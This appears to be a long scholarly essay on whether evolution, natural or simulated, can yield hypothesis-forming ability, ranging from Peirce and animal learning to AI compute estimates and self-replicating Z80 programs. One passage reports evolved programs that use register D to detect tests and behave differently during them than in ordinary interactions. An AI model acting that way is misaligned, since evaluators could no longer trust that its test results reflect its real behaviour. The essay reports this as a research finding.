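Peirce came to believe that evolution had given people a talent for generating hypotheses. Any surprising fact has countless possible explanations, yet scientists often find a good one after a few attempts. *Peircean abduction* (Paavola, 2005) recounts Peirce's remark that a scientist who gets a surprising result in the laboratory doesn't start by asking what the dowager empress was doing five hours earlier. If that guess had as good a chance as the sensible ones, he thought, science would never have made progress.

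In *The Architecture of Theories* (1891), Peirce supposed that the world's mathematical physicists would need about half a century to test one theory of molecules, and that there might be trillions of possible theories. With just one trillion candidates, finding the right one by testing them in random order would take 25 trillion years on average.

Peirce's explanation was that human minds developed under the same laws they try to guess. One such law is that a moving body, left to itself, travels in a straight line. Peirce held that no curve is simpler than another in itself. A straight line looks simple because light travels in straight lines, which makes a line seen end-on appear as a point. Light travels this way because of the same laws of dynamics that govern the moving body. Galileo could therefore get far in mechanics with surprisingly few experiments by trusting what seemed natural.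 In his *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), Peirce treated it as all but demonstrated that minds formed under such pervasive laws would tend to guess them.

He thought this instinct was wrong more often than right, but right far more often than it would be by chance. He likened it to the instinct of a newly hatched chick, which pecks at food without working through every possible theory of what to do.

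One objection is that "instinct" merely names what needs explaining. Paavola takes this objection seriously and suggests that some good guesses rest on clues the guesser has noticed unconsciously. Peirce gave an example from his own life. When someone stole his watch on a boat, he lined up the waiters and talked to each of them. He found no clue but forced himself to pick a suspect anyway, and he turned out to be right. He explained this by citing experiments he had run with the psychologist Joseph Jastrow, in which people guessed changes in the pressure on their fingertips better than chance even when they felt no change. Guesses like these require sharp senses and a good memory, but no inborn knowledge of nature's laws.

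Another objection is that the argument is circular. The idea that human minds are in tune with nature is itself a hypothesis, so anyone who uses it to justify abduction is already relying on abduction. Bellucci and Pietarinen (2020), in *Peirce on the Justification of Abduction*, accept that there is a circle but deny that it is vicious, because Peirce goes on to test the hypothesis against the history of science. That test is weaker than it looks, because historians know much more about the guesses that worked than about those that scientists quickly dropped, so the record overstates the success rate.

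The most serious difficulty concerns subjects far from everyday life. No ancestor of ours had more children because of a correct hunch about atoms, so selection can't have favoured such hunches directly. Peirce conceded much of this. He expected laws to seem less simple the further physics moved from the phenomena that had shaped the mind, and he rightly doubted that the laws of mechanics hold for single atoms. In *Charles Sanders Peirce and the Abduction of Einstein*, de Waal replies on Peirce's behalf that our ability to guess developed over the whole history of life, not just the age of science, so it probably reflects the deeper logic of the world as well as its surface.

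This reply doesn't seem to work. A longer history gives selection more time, but selection still acts only on differences that affect survival and reproduction, and for nearly all of that history those involved food, mates and predators. More plausibly, selection supplied general abilities, such as looking for causes and reasoning by analogy, and people developed physics by combining these with mathematics, instruments and many failed attempts. Peirce used "instinct" for both inherited habits and those picked up from tradition, because he found the two hard to tell apart. The success of physics is therefore poor evidence of what selection achieved on its own.

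### Selection for learning in fruit flies

Biologists have tested a modest version of Peirce's idea, that selection makes animals better at learning the regularities their ancestors lived with. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental Evolution of Learning Ability in Fruit Flies*, let flies lay eggs on two fruit-flavoured jellies, one of which contained quinine, which is bitter. Hours later they offered the same two flavours without quinine and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the flavour that had not contained it. They switched the bitter flavour each generation, so an inborn preference for one flavour did not help.

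From about the fifteenth generation, the flies clearly tended to avoid the flavour that had been bitter. Over the experiment's 51 generations, they evolved faster learning and better memory. They also did better with unfamiliar flavours, so they hadn't merely evolved a response to two particular fruits. In a 2003 follow-up, Mery and Kawecki found that the improvement had a drawback, as larvae from the selected populations competed less well when food was scarce.

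In *Components of Change in the Evolution of Learning and Unlearned Preference*, Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens (2009) tested when selection favours learning in flies. Over 30 generations, they varied how reliably a fly's experience indicated the best choice and how predictable that choice was from one generation to the next. Learning evolved when experience was reliable and the best choice kept changing. When experience was a poor guide and the best choice stayed the same, selection worked against learning. A changing environment is therefore not enough to favour learning, because what an individual learns must also remain true long enough to be useful.

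Their later experiment, *Experimental Evolution of Prepared Learning* (2014), comes closest to Peirce's idea that evolution shaped how we guess. For 40 generations, some populations of flies lived in conditions where odour was a reliable sign of quinine and colour was not. These flies evolved to learn more quickly from odours and more slowly from colours, which had been useless to their ancestors. If human guessing evolved in a similar way, we should be worse at guessing the kinds of explanation that were useless to our ancestors.

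These experiments fall far short of showing how abduction could originate. The flies could already learn when the experiments began, and they learned only an association. The experimenters also directed selection by choosing which eggs to keep.

### Explanatory inference in animals

If abduction evolved gradually, some other animals might have simpler forms of it. The best evidence comes from experiments in which an associative learner and a causal reasoner should behave differently.

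In *Causal Reasoning in Rats* (Blaisdell et al., 2006), rats learned that a light came before a tone and, separately, that the same light came before food. A rat that later heard the tone could infer that the light had probably come on and that food was due. Some rats then received a new lever that produced the tone. A rat that had just caused the tone had no reason to infer that the light had come on, and these rats checked for food less often than rats that only heard the tone. If the rats had simply associated the tone with food, both groups would have checked equally often. In Pearl's scheme, this distinction between seeing and doing separates causal models from correlations.

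In 2009, Dominic Dwyer and colleagues offered a simpler explanation, that pressing a lever gets in the way of visiting the food tray. Blaisdell's team had partly anticipated this with a control. When a noise had come directly before food in training, rats checked the tray just as much whether or not they had caused the noise. But a direct link with food may be strong enough to overcome the interference, so the control doesn't rule out Dwyer's explanation.

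New Caledonian crows, which make tools in the wild, have caused a similar dispute. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) mentions a crow called Betty that, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. In 2016, Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that wild-caught crows of the same species often bend twigs when they make tools, so what looks like insight may be a habit of the species applied to a new material. Crows also drop stones into tubes of water to bring floating food within reach, and they choose objects that sink over ones that float. But they do badly when a hidden pipe connects two tubes, which suggests that they may depend on seeing the food move closer.

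Alex Taylor and colleagues (2012), in *New Caledonian Crows Reason About Hidden Causal Agents*, tested whether crows infer an unseen cause. A stick poked out of a hide near where the crows were feeding. In one condition, the crows saw a person enter the hide before the stick moved and leave afterwards. In the other, they saw nobody enter or leave, and they looked toward the hide more and gave up feeding more often, as if they thought that whatever had moved the stick was still inside. However, they could instead have learned a simpler rule, that the stick stays still once somebody has walked out.

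The psychologist Mike Oaksford argued in 2008 that inferring a cause from its effect isn't enough for abduction. He thought an abductive reasoner must also consider a range of possible causes, and that this requires language. That seems too strict for hypothesis selection, since an animal could weigh two possibilities without words for them. He is right, though, that inferring one familiar cause from one effect is a modest achievement. The rats and crows may well select among causes, but none of these experiments clearly shows an animal generating a kind of explanation that its training or its species' habits hadn't already supplied.

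### The argument from evolution to machines

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers both used human evolution to argue that people can build intelligent machines. Moravec compared the situation to flight, since birds, bats and insects had shown that flying was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. Chalmers's argument runs roughly as follows:

> Evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, without a miracle. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.

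Few scientists would dispute the first premise, so the argument depends almost entirely on the second. Shulman and Bostrom describe two ways to support it. Both start by assuming that, because intelligence evolved, its evolution can't have been very difficult.

The next step in the first way of arguing is that a problem evolution solved without great difficulty shouldn't be extremely difficult for engineers, so they will probably solve it fairly soon. This step requires some independent reason to trust engineers' ability. It also has little bearing on what undirected selection can do, because engineers might succeed by a quite different method.

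The second argument adds instead that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the relevant part of evolution. This bears much more directly on whether artificial systems could evolve abduction. The argument could fail because intelligence may have been an extraordinary fluke or because the computation may be too large.

### Whether human intelligence was a fluke

Evolution may have needed a lot of luck to produce intelligence, even though it succeeded on the one planet anyone has been able to observe, because nobody could have observed a planet where it failed. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that intelligence evolves on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence reaches only those in a position to observe it.

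Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. Suppose there are 1,000 planets with life, and two hypotheses seem equally likely at first. Either intelligence evolves easily and appears on 100 of the planets, or it is hard to evolve and appears on only one. Assume that each planet where it evolves has the same number of inhabitants.

The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) holds that people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers who actually exist in some suitable group, such as intelligent beings. On both hypotheses, every intelligent being lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so our existence fits both equally well and the odds stay even.

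Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), our existence also favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. There are 100 times as many observers if intelligence is easy to evolve, so the odds become 100 to 1 in favour of "easy". With the one-in-10<sup>1000</sup> version, the shift is so large that hardly any biological evidence could reverse it.

SIA therefore rescues the evolutionary argument almost automatically, which is a good reason to be suspicious of it. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, anyone who accepts SIA and gives even a tiny probability to the existence of infinitely many observers like us must become certain that they exist. Few people would accept a conclusion about the size of the universe on that basis. SIA also favours a level of difficulty that makes late, isolated civilisations like ours common, rather than the easiest possible evolution, because intelligence arose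 late on Earth and there is no sign of aliens.

Under SSA, biological evidence matters more, and the most useful kind is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same ability independently. Our existence required complex brains to evolve in our own lineage, however unlikely that was, but not in octopuses. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence, in lineages that split from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago. If such abilities were extremely unlikely to evolve, they would probably not have appeared several times on one planet.

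This evidence can't show that neurons were easy to evolve, because all these animals inherited them from the same ancestor. The animals may also have inherited some less obvious advantage. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. Octopus and crow intelligence might also be a dead end, like a chess program that plays superbly but can't grow into a general reasoner. No other living species has reached the human level, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, since the first species to get there may prevent others from doing so.

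The timing of human evolution is separate evidence of how much luck it needed. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983 that evolution had to pass through several "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the whole period in which Earth can support life. If n such steps all fall within a habitable period of length T, the chance that they are finished by time t is (t/T)<sup>n</sup>. Suppose T is 5.5 billion years and humans arrived 1.1 billion years before its end, so that t/T is 0.8. With one hard step, 80 per cent of the planets that complete it would do so at least as early as Earth did. With seven steps the figure is 0.8<sup>7</sup>, or 21 per cent, and with 100 it is about two in ten billion. Evolution therefore can't have needed hundreds of hard steps. Very probably, no more than one of them fell in the six million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees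 separated.

However, the formula doesn't include the difficulty of the steps. A step that typically takes ten billion years leaves the same pattern on the planets that succeed as one that typically takes a trillion. Carter thought that intelligence was probably rare. If it usually evolved quickly, it should have appeared on Earth much sooner, and there is no reason for its typical time to match the lifetime of a star. The remaining possibility is that it typically takes far longer than the time available on Earth.

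Where the hard steps in evolution occurred matters a great deal for artificial systems. If they were the origin of life or of complex cells, a programmer can skip them by supplying a working substrate. If one was the first nervous system, a programmer can skip it by supplying simulated neurons, but has then supplied one of the most important ingredients rather than letting it evolve. Convergent evolution gives some reason to think that the path from simple nervous systems to crow-like intelligence was not extremely hard. The main evidence that the path from there to science was not extremely hard either is that there has been little time for hard steps since the split from chimpanzees.

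### How much computing it would take

Even if evolving intelligence takes no special luck, it may take an enormous amount of trial and error. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computing power needed to simulate all the nervous systems in Earth's history. They count only nervous systems because a programmer wouldn't have to re-evolve the chemistry of cells.

They start with about 10<sup>19</sup> insects. Assuming that each has 10<sup>5</sup> neurons, like a fruit fly, they get 10<sup>24</sup> neurons, which they multiply by ten to cover all other animals. (Humans before agriculture had fewer than 10<sup>18</sup> neurons in total, too few to affect the estimate.) They then suppose that a computer must simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, which means running 10<sup>25</sup> neurons a billion times faster than in nature.

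The total depends on the cost of simulating one neuron. The unit is FLOPS, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs per second.

| How detailed the simulated neurons are | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated together | 1 to 10 | 10<sup>34</sup> to 10<sup>35</sup> |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10<sup>37</sup> |
| Electrically realistic neurons | 1.2 million | about 10<sup>40</sup> |
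| Realistic neurons with many compartments | about 10<sup>9</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> |

Shulman and Bostrom give the overall range as 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup>, but their inputs put the lower end at 10<sup>34</sup>. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote reached 10<sup>16</sup>. They noted that ordinary computers had recently taken about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. At that rate, supercomputers would take about 120 years to reach the lowest figure in the table and nearly 190 to reach the highest.

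Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in 2020 as part of a forecast of when transformative AI (AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution) would become affordable. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) sets out the calculation. Cotra assumed 10<sup>21</sup> animals alive at any time, each with a nervous system performing about 10<sup>4</sup> operations per second, as in a nematode worm, over roughly 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. That gives a total of 10<sup>41</sup> operations. Performing them in one year would take about 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> FLOPS, close to the lowest estimate in the table above. Cotra gave this "evolution anchor" only 10 per cent of the weight in the forecast and treated it as a soft upper limit. By 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt considered such biological comparisons less useful than direct evidence of AI progress.

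Computers are still far short of these figures. In November 2025, El Capitan, the fastest machine on the TOP500 list of supercomputers, reached about 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPS. Clusters of AI chips are faster because they do less precise arithmetic. But even a million chips, each performing 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, would reach only 10<sup>22</sup>, a trillion times too slow for the row that requires the least computation.

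A literal rerun of evolution would be very wasteful, though, and Shulman and Bostrom list several ways to reduce the computation. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and much of natural selection acts on things like the contest between immune systems and parasites. Selection also often doesn't favour intelligence, because it requires extra energy and slows growth. A programmer could avoid all this, shorten each creature's test and arrange a smooth series of increasingly difficult problems. Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether this would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). With the million-chip cluster, a reduction of 10 orders of magnitude would not be enough for any row of the table, and 25 would be enough for all of them.

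The estimate also leaves out some computation, most importantly what it would take to simulate the physical world in which evolution happened. Ahuja and Schmidt collected the proposed corrections, which vary widely. One critic's estimate for a simulated environment was far too small to change the total, while another's estimate for a molecular simulation of the whole Earth raised it to 10<sup>60</sup> operations. Ege Erdil got 10<sup>45</sup> by calculating how much computation all the sunlight reaching Earth could power at the theoretical limit of efficiency. When Ahuja and Schmidt used the efficiency of the human body instead, they got 2 × 10<sup>40</sup>. Erdil also suggested adding up to six orders of magnitude for the possibility that Earth was lucky.

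Some of the savings in computation would also change what the experiment shows. If the programmer tests creatures on reasoning problems and copies the best ones, the programmer is breeding for intelligence, much as Mery and Kawecki bred for learning. Skipping the evolution of cell chemistry, or using neuron models that need less computation, leaves selection as undirected as before. Shulman and Bostrom could count every saving because they were asking whether engineers could evolve intelligence by any means, but an experiment on whether abduction can arise without being a target can use only the savings that leave selection undirected.

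## Self-replicating programs that arise from random code

Selection can't begin until something makes copies. In most evolutionary software, including Avida, a programmer provides the ability to copy. A few experiments instead start from random material, and nothing evolves unless some of it happens to copy itself.

### Barricelli's numbers and Pargellis's Amoeba

Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first known experiments with artificial organisms in 1953, on a computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. His system was a row of 512 cells, each empty or holding a whole number. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the system and sets out its rules. In each generation, the number 3 copies itself three cells to the right, and −3 copies itself three cells to the left. If a number lands where another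 number stood in the previous generation, it makes a second copy, at a distance determined by the other number. Further rules determine what happens when two different numbers land in the same cell.

In Barricelli's simulations, some numbers formed groups that spread as a unit, and parasites appeared that could copy themselves only beside a host. He reported that damaged groups repaired themselves, though he lacked the resources to test this properly. His rules already made every number copy itself, so only the partnerships between numbers arose on their own.

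In the 1990s, A. N. Pargellis developed Amoeba, a world of computer programs in which self-copying had to arise by chance from random sequences of instructions. One version used a set of 32 instructions, chosen so that a random sequence would need nine essential ones to copy itself. *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000) describes colonies whose members needed only seven, because neighbours shared the pointers that mark which instruction to run next. If each essential instruction has to be one particular choice out of 32, needing two fewer makes a self-copying sequence 32 × 32 = 1,024 times as likely.

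*Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World* (Greenbaum and Pargellis, 2017) found that the random code in Amoeba changes before any self-copier appears. Some instructions become more common, then short fragments of code spread through memory, and sometimes these fragments combine into a self-copier.

### Self-copiers in a soup of random programs

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used a language with ten instructions. Two copy a byte from one place to another. The others move the pointers that mark those places, add or subtract 1, or repeat a stretch of code. Only ten of a byte's 256 possible values are instructions, so most random bytes do nothing.

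The "soup" starts with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. In every round, or epoch, the computer joins the programs in random pairs to make 128-byte strips and runs each strip from the left for a limited number of steps. Code and data share the strip, so a running program can overwrite itself or its partner. The computer then cuts each strip in half and returns both halves to the soup.

A self-copier can be a short loop. One example reads the first byte of its own half, writes it at the far end of its partner's half, moves the read and write pointers toward each other and repeats. This reverses the code, but the program is a palindrome, so the copy works. That copy can then overwrite other partners, and soon most of the soup consists of its descendants. The researchers detected these takeovers by compressing the soup, since a file full of copies compresses much further than random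 bytes.

Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 epochs in about 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. They did so in only 3 of 1,000 runs that lasted 128 epochs, so they seldom came from the initial random bytes. Even when the researchers added a single hand-written self-copier, it took over within 128 epochs in only 22 per cent of runs, partly because a partner's code can destroy it before it runs. Switching off random mutation made little difference. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another.

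Two members of that team later helped revise this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that recognises a self-copier without waiting for it to take over. This let them compare running programs in pairs with generating new programs at random.

| Where the programs come from | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Running programs in pairs | 5,000,000 |
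| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the mix found in paired runs just before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 counted as an instruction | 94,000 |

(The value 64 helps because it can set the two pointers exactly one program length apart.)

Interaction is about six times better than uniform guessing, but guessing from a well-chosen mix of bytes is even better. A person who knew what a self-copier needs chose that mix, so the last two rows don't show an undesigned route to self-copying. The third row suggests that interaction helps partly by changing which bytes are common, much as Greenbaum and Pargellis saw in Amoeba. Interaction is also necessary after the first self-copier appears, because a program that never meets another has nothing to overwrite.

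The first self-copier therefore arises largely by chance, as it must if selection can't start without one. The odds depend heavily on the programming language. None appeared in SUBLEQ, where the shortest self-copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write took 60 bytes. They also tried a variant in which 25 bytes were enough, and still found none after billions of executions.

Some substrates rule out self-copying, however long the experiment runs. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) constructed a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells that change according to a fixed local rule. It can perform any computation a computer can, but it cannot sustain self-replication. Its moving parts mark the cells they visit, and any part that meets another's marks stops, so a part can compute within its own area but cannot pass on what is needed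 to build a copy.

### Copying and arithmetic in the same program

There are no rewards in the soup, so selection favors little except better copying. Cicala and colleagues added the task of computing a polynomial. They divided 524,288 random programs into 32 niches, each with its own polynomial, such as 2n, n² + n or n³. The programs are 32 bytes long and use the instructions of the Z80, a commercial microprocessor. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so a program has to square a number by repeated addition.

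In each epoch, the computer replaces one random byte in about 1 program in 64. It tests a program by placing a number from 0 to 15 in a storage slot called register D, running the program alone for up to 512 instructions and reading the answer from another slot, register E. Answering three inputs correctly raises a program's chance of interacting from 30 to 100 per cent, minus a deduction for running slowly. Programs interact as they do in the soup.

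Self-copying programs appeared reliably over a million epochs. The first kind to spread was the "Load–Push" program, which copies itself two bytes at a time with a chain of paired instructions so long that it fills all 32 bytes and leaves no room for other code. As Load–Push programs spread, they overwrote programs that could solve arithmetic tasks, so the population solved fewer of them.

Later, a second kind of self-replicating program took over. It uses the Z80's block-copy instruction, LDIR, which copies a whole stretch of memory. A minimal version needs only four bytes, which leaves 28 free for other code. One evolved program for n + 1 uses six bytes to copy itself and three to add 1 to the input, put the answer in register E and stop. The number of solved tasks rose again, always after LDIR programs had spread.

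LDIR programs also withstand mutation better, and they replaced Load–Push programs even when the researchers removed the tasks. The replacement was slower without tasks, even though every program then interacted at every opportunity. When the researchers disabled LDIR and two similar instructions, a more complicated copier evolved, with an explicit loop that copies one byte at a time. It consistently took over when there were tasks, but without them it had not fully taken over after ten million epochs.

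This is close to second-order improvement at the level of a lineage, because a change in how programs copy themselves made other abilities easier to evolve. But the change mostly removed a handicap. In a control experiment, the computer did the copying and programs could use all 32 bytes for arithmetic. They solved the quadratic tasks in more than 96 per cent of runs on average, compared with roughly 50 to 60 per cent when copying had to evolve. They solved the cubic tasks in 21 to 31 per cent of runs, compared with 4 to 7 per cent when copying had to evolve.

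The deduction for slow running had a less expected effect. If a program passes the test after k instructions on average, its chance of interacting is

p = 1 − C·k/512,

where C is usually 0.3. A program that runs for all 512 instructions interacts 70 per cent of the time, while one that stops after 26 does so 98 per cent of the time. Programs accordingly evolved to halt as soon as they had the answer.

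Halting can also prevent a program from copying itself, and copying during a test is useless because the computer discards the copy. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to behave differently during tests and interactions. Register D holds the input during a test, so it is non-zero for 15 of the 16 possible inputs, but it is always zero during an interaction. These programs halt when D is non-zero and continue when it is zero. A program for n² did something similar in fewer bytes. During a test, the processor reads the two bytes of the copy instruction as part of a memory address and copies nothing. When D is zero, the program jumps back to a point one byte further along, where the processor reads the same two bytes as a copy instruction.

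### Stepping stones and the case against fixed objectives

Most interactions in this system take place between neighbours in the same niche, but one time in twenty a program's partner comes from anywhere in the population, which lets code migrate between niches. Without migration, the programs solved nothing beyond linear polynomials. Performance on the harder tasks also suffered when half of the partners came from anywhere in the population.

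Cicala and colleagues also gave each polynomial a separate run with all 524,288 programs, 32 times as many as in a niche. These runs solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest. Giving partial credit for answers close to the right one made no significant difference. The connected niches did far better with the same total amount of computation.

Programs for easier tasks served as stepping stones to harder ones. For example, a loop that adds a number to itself is useful for one polynomial and can later become part of the solution to another. To find out which tasks had helped, the researchers recorded the last solved niche each lineage passed through. These records don't establish where the useful code originated. A second experiment, in which the whole population worked through a series of tasks in order, provides better evidence. Populations given a series based on the recorded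 ancestry did much better on quadratic and cubic tasks than those given a series that began n, n², n³.

Two programs from the runs with built-in copying may explain why the obvious order failed. The program for n² + n takes eight bytes and adds n to a running total n + 1 times. The program for n² does the same thing and then subtracts n, which brings it to nine bytes, even though n² is the simpler expression on paper. Someone designing a series of lessons for evolving programs can easily get the order wrong.

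Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued in *Abandoning Objectives* that scoring progress toward a goal often fails because a fitness function can reject the intermediate steps needed to reach it. Their example is the woven finger trap, a tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart seems like progress but tightens the trap, and escaping requires pushing them together first. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious the goal, the less information its score gives about which way to go. Valiant's parity functions are an extreme case of this problem.

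Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards behaviour that differs from what has already appeared. When simulated robots had to find their way through a maze, it reached the goal in far fewer trials than a search that rewarded progress toward it. It also evolved two-legged robots that walked further. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that it doesn't solve every hard search problem, and someone still has to decide which differences in behaviour count.

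The niche experiment supports the part of this argument about stepping stones, but not the part about abandoning objectives, because every niche had a fixed target and the researchers chose all 32. It helped to have many targets at once, with some exchange between them. If abduction also depends on stepping stones, they may be abilities that are useful for quite different reasons, and nobody knows in advance which abilities those are.

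### Cooperation under an energy budget

In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) gave random Z80 programs a limited supply of energy. Each program receives 24 units per epoch, and each instruction uses one unit. Paired programs run at the same time in shared memory, and the one with more energy is more likely to execute the next instruction. The researchers also added a STEAL instruction, which takes energy from the partner but wastes a fifth of it.

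Suppose a self-copier needs 11 instructions and a theft takes 10 units of energy. If neither program steals, each ends with 24 − 11 = 13 units. If only one steals, it ends with 21 and its victim with 3. If both steal, each ends with 11. In the short run, each program always does better by stealing, but two programs that steal from each other end with less than two that don't.

Self-copying programs evolved from random bytes, and stealing energy stayed rare even though programs were paired at random and had no memory of earlier encounters. Jha and colleagues explain that programs that steal drain the energy they need to finish copying themselves, while other programs build up reserves and run faster in later encounters. "Cooperation" here means only that programs don't steal energy, and they still reproduce by overwriting their partners.

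The wasted energy can't be the whole explanation. In a version that made STEAL easier to evolve, thieves made up about a fifth of the population whether a theft passed on 25 or 95 per cent of the energy. Timing may also matter. In a simplified model, thieves take over if energy after the encounter determines who copies itself, but die out if energy before the encounter does. When the timing could evolve too, cooperators won unless mutual stealing created energy, and even then many survived.

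Cooperation also broke down more easily when some places supplied more energy than others. Populations in which programs met random partners then collapsed into simple, low-energy programs, but populations in which programs interacted only with neighbours did not. In another version, programs could earn energy by adding a fixed number to their own input or by adding their partner's input to it. The second task earned more energy if both programs did it, but left a program worse off if its partner did the first. The programs came to favour the second task. The researchers had rewarded both kinds of arithmetic, but not restraint from stealing.

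### What the researchers supplied

All these systems need an interpreter, the software or hardware that carries out each instruction. The other ingredients differ.

| Experiment | Supplied ingredients | What arose on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Barricelli's number world | Rules that make every number copy itself, and rules for collisions | Groups that spread as a unit, parasites |
| Amoeba | A set of instructions, limited memory and processor time | Self-copying, colonies |
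| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | Instructions that copy one byte, programs of fixed length, repeated pairing | Self-copying programs and their takeover |
| Cicala and colleagues | A block-copy instruction, pairing, 32 tasks, a test, a charge for slow running, migration | Self-copying, compact copiers, arithmetic loops, conditional halting |
| Jha and colleagues | Z80 instructions, pairing, an energy budget, STEAL, paid tasks in some runs | Self-copying, restraint from stealing |

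Some of these ingredients make self-replication easier in ways that are not obvious. Pairing puts another program's memory beside a potential self-copier, so a copy always has somewhere to go. The minimal LDIR copier works in four bytes only because the computer sets several registers to suitable values before each run. A program that had to set them itself would be longer and would arise by chance less often.

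### The distance from forming hypotheses

Computing a polynomial such as n² + n isn't abduction. The program takes in a number and returns another, with no observation to explain and no candidate explanations to choose from.

The population as a whole arguably does something closer to abduction. The only feedback is whether programs pass or fail, yet the population eventually contains programs that match a polynomial it was never given. In effect, mutation generates guesses and the test eliminates the bad ones. But no individual program can do this. If the researchers changed a niche's polynomial, its programs would keep computing the old one until a suitable mutation or migrant arrived.

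A better test would give a program the first few values of an unfamiliar polynomial and ask for the next. For example, if the first two values on a straight line are 3 and 5, the next is 7. But if every task used a straight line, a program could pass by always doubling the second value and subtracting the first (2 × 5 − 3 = 7). The test would therefore have to include kinds of rule that none of the program's ancestors had encountered.

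Conditional halting is more interesting because whether a program is in a test or an interaction is a hidden fact about its situation, and the value in register D is evidence about it. The researchers had not put zero there as a signal, but selection favoured programs that used it as one. Yet the response is fixed. If the researchers put a non-zero value in D during interactions, these programs would stop before copying themselves, and none of them could detect the mistake or adjust to it. Mery and Kawecki's flies, by contrast, could learn a new association during their lives. The programs' inability to adjust also rules out self-correction in the sense used here.

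### Whether novelty runs out

A program that formed hypotheses would probably need far more than 32 bytes, so it matters a great deal whether these systems could keep producing new abilities if they had more room. Researchers call this kind of continuing evolution "open-ended".

Barricelli's larger experiments ran for up to 5,000 generations and ended in what he called "organized homogeneity", in which one simple organism spread across the whole row and the pattern then only repeated. He reported that he could avoid this by using different collision rules in different regions, or by running several worlds in parallel and exchanging pieces between them. Cicala and colleagues use much the same idea in their niches with migration.

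Agüera y Arcas and colleagues offer some evidence that change can continue after a takeover. In their own Z80 experiments, several kinds of self-copier often coexisted until programs with block-copy instructions displaced them. But these changes mainly improved copying. Cicala and colleagues obtained more complex arithmetic by increasing the number of niches to 64, which led to programs for sixth-degree polynomials. They still think the 32-byte limit restricts what their programs can do.

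More space doesn't necessarily help. In *Hash Chemistry*, Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) studied a grid on which connected patterns compete and the winner copies itself over the loser. A hash function, a fixed formula that gives any pattern an arbitrary score, determines which pattern wins. On grids up to 300 cells wide, typical patterns stayed at two or three cells, yet new ones kept appearing throughout runs of 20,000 steps. On larger grids, a single structure often grew until it filled about 65 per cent of the space. The scores no longer mattered much, because larger structures competed more often and so made more copies of themselves.

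On the smaller grids, the number of distinct patterns keeps rising but their size doesn't, so whether evolution has stalled there depends on the measure. The number of patterns seems too generous a measure, because shuffling a pack of cards also produces a new order almost every time. Complexity can be misleading too. Lehman and Stanley describe a controversial view in biology that complexity grows mainly as a by-product of random variation, and that strong selection can even hold it back. If so, programs could keep getting more complicated without getting better at anything. New abilities are a more relevant measure, and so far each of these systems has produced only a few.

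## Digital organisms that evolve learning and the capacity to evolve

The self-copying programs that arise from random code stay small and do little besides copy themselves. Researchers who want to study what selection can do after that point usually write the first self-copying program themselves. The ecologist Thomas Ray did this around 1990 in Tierra, where an 80-instruction program copied itself with occasional errors in a limited memory. Shorter programs soon evolved, including parasites that had lost their own copying code and ran a neighbour's. Ray set no goals for the programs, and they mostly became better at copying themselves and exploiting one another.

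Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and others built Avida in the 1990s. Avida also rewards certain computations, so researchers can use it to ask whether selection builds abilities unrelated to copying, such as learning.

### A complex function and its stepping stones

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida to study how a complicated ability evolves, namely computing a logic function called EQU. EQU compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's only logic instruction is "nand", which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. EQU takes at least five nand operations, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

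Each population began with 3,600 copies of a hand-written ancestor that could copy itself but couldn't do any logic. Organisms earned extra processor time by performing any of nine logic functions. The simplest doubled an organism's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32.

EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations in which the researchers also rewarded simpler functions. It never evolved in 50 other populations in which they rewarded only EQU, even though these produced about 1.8 times as many different programs. Without rewards for simpler functions, selection could not preserve partial progress, so a complete EQU program had to appear by chance.

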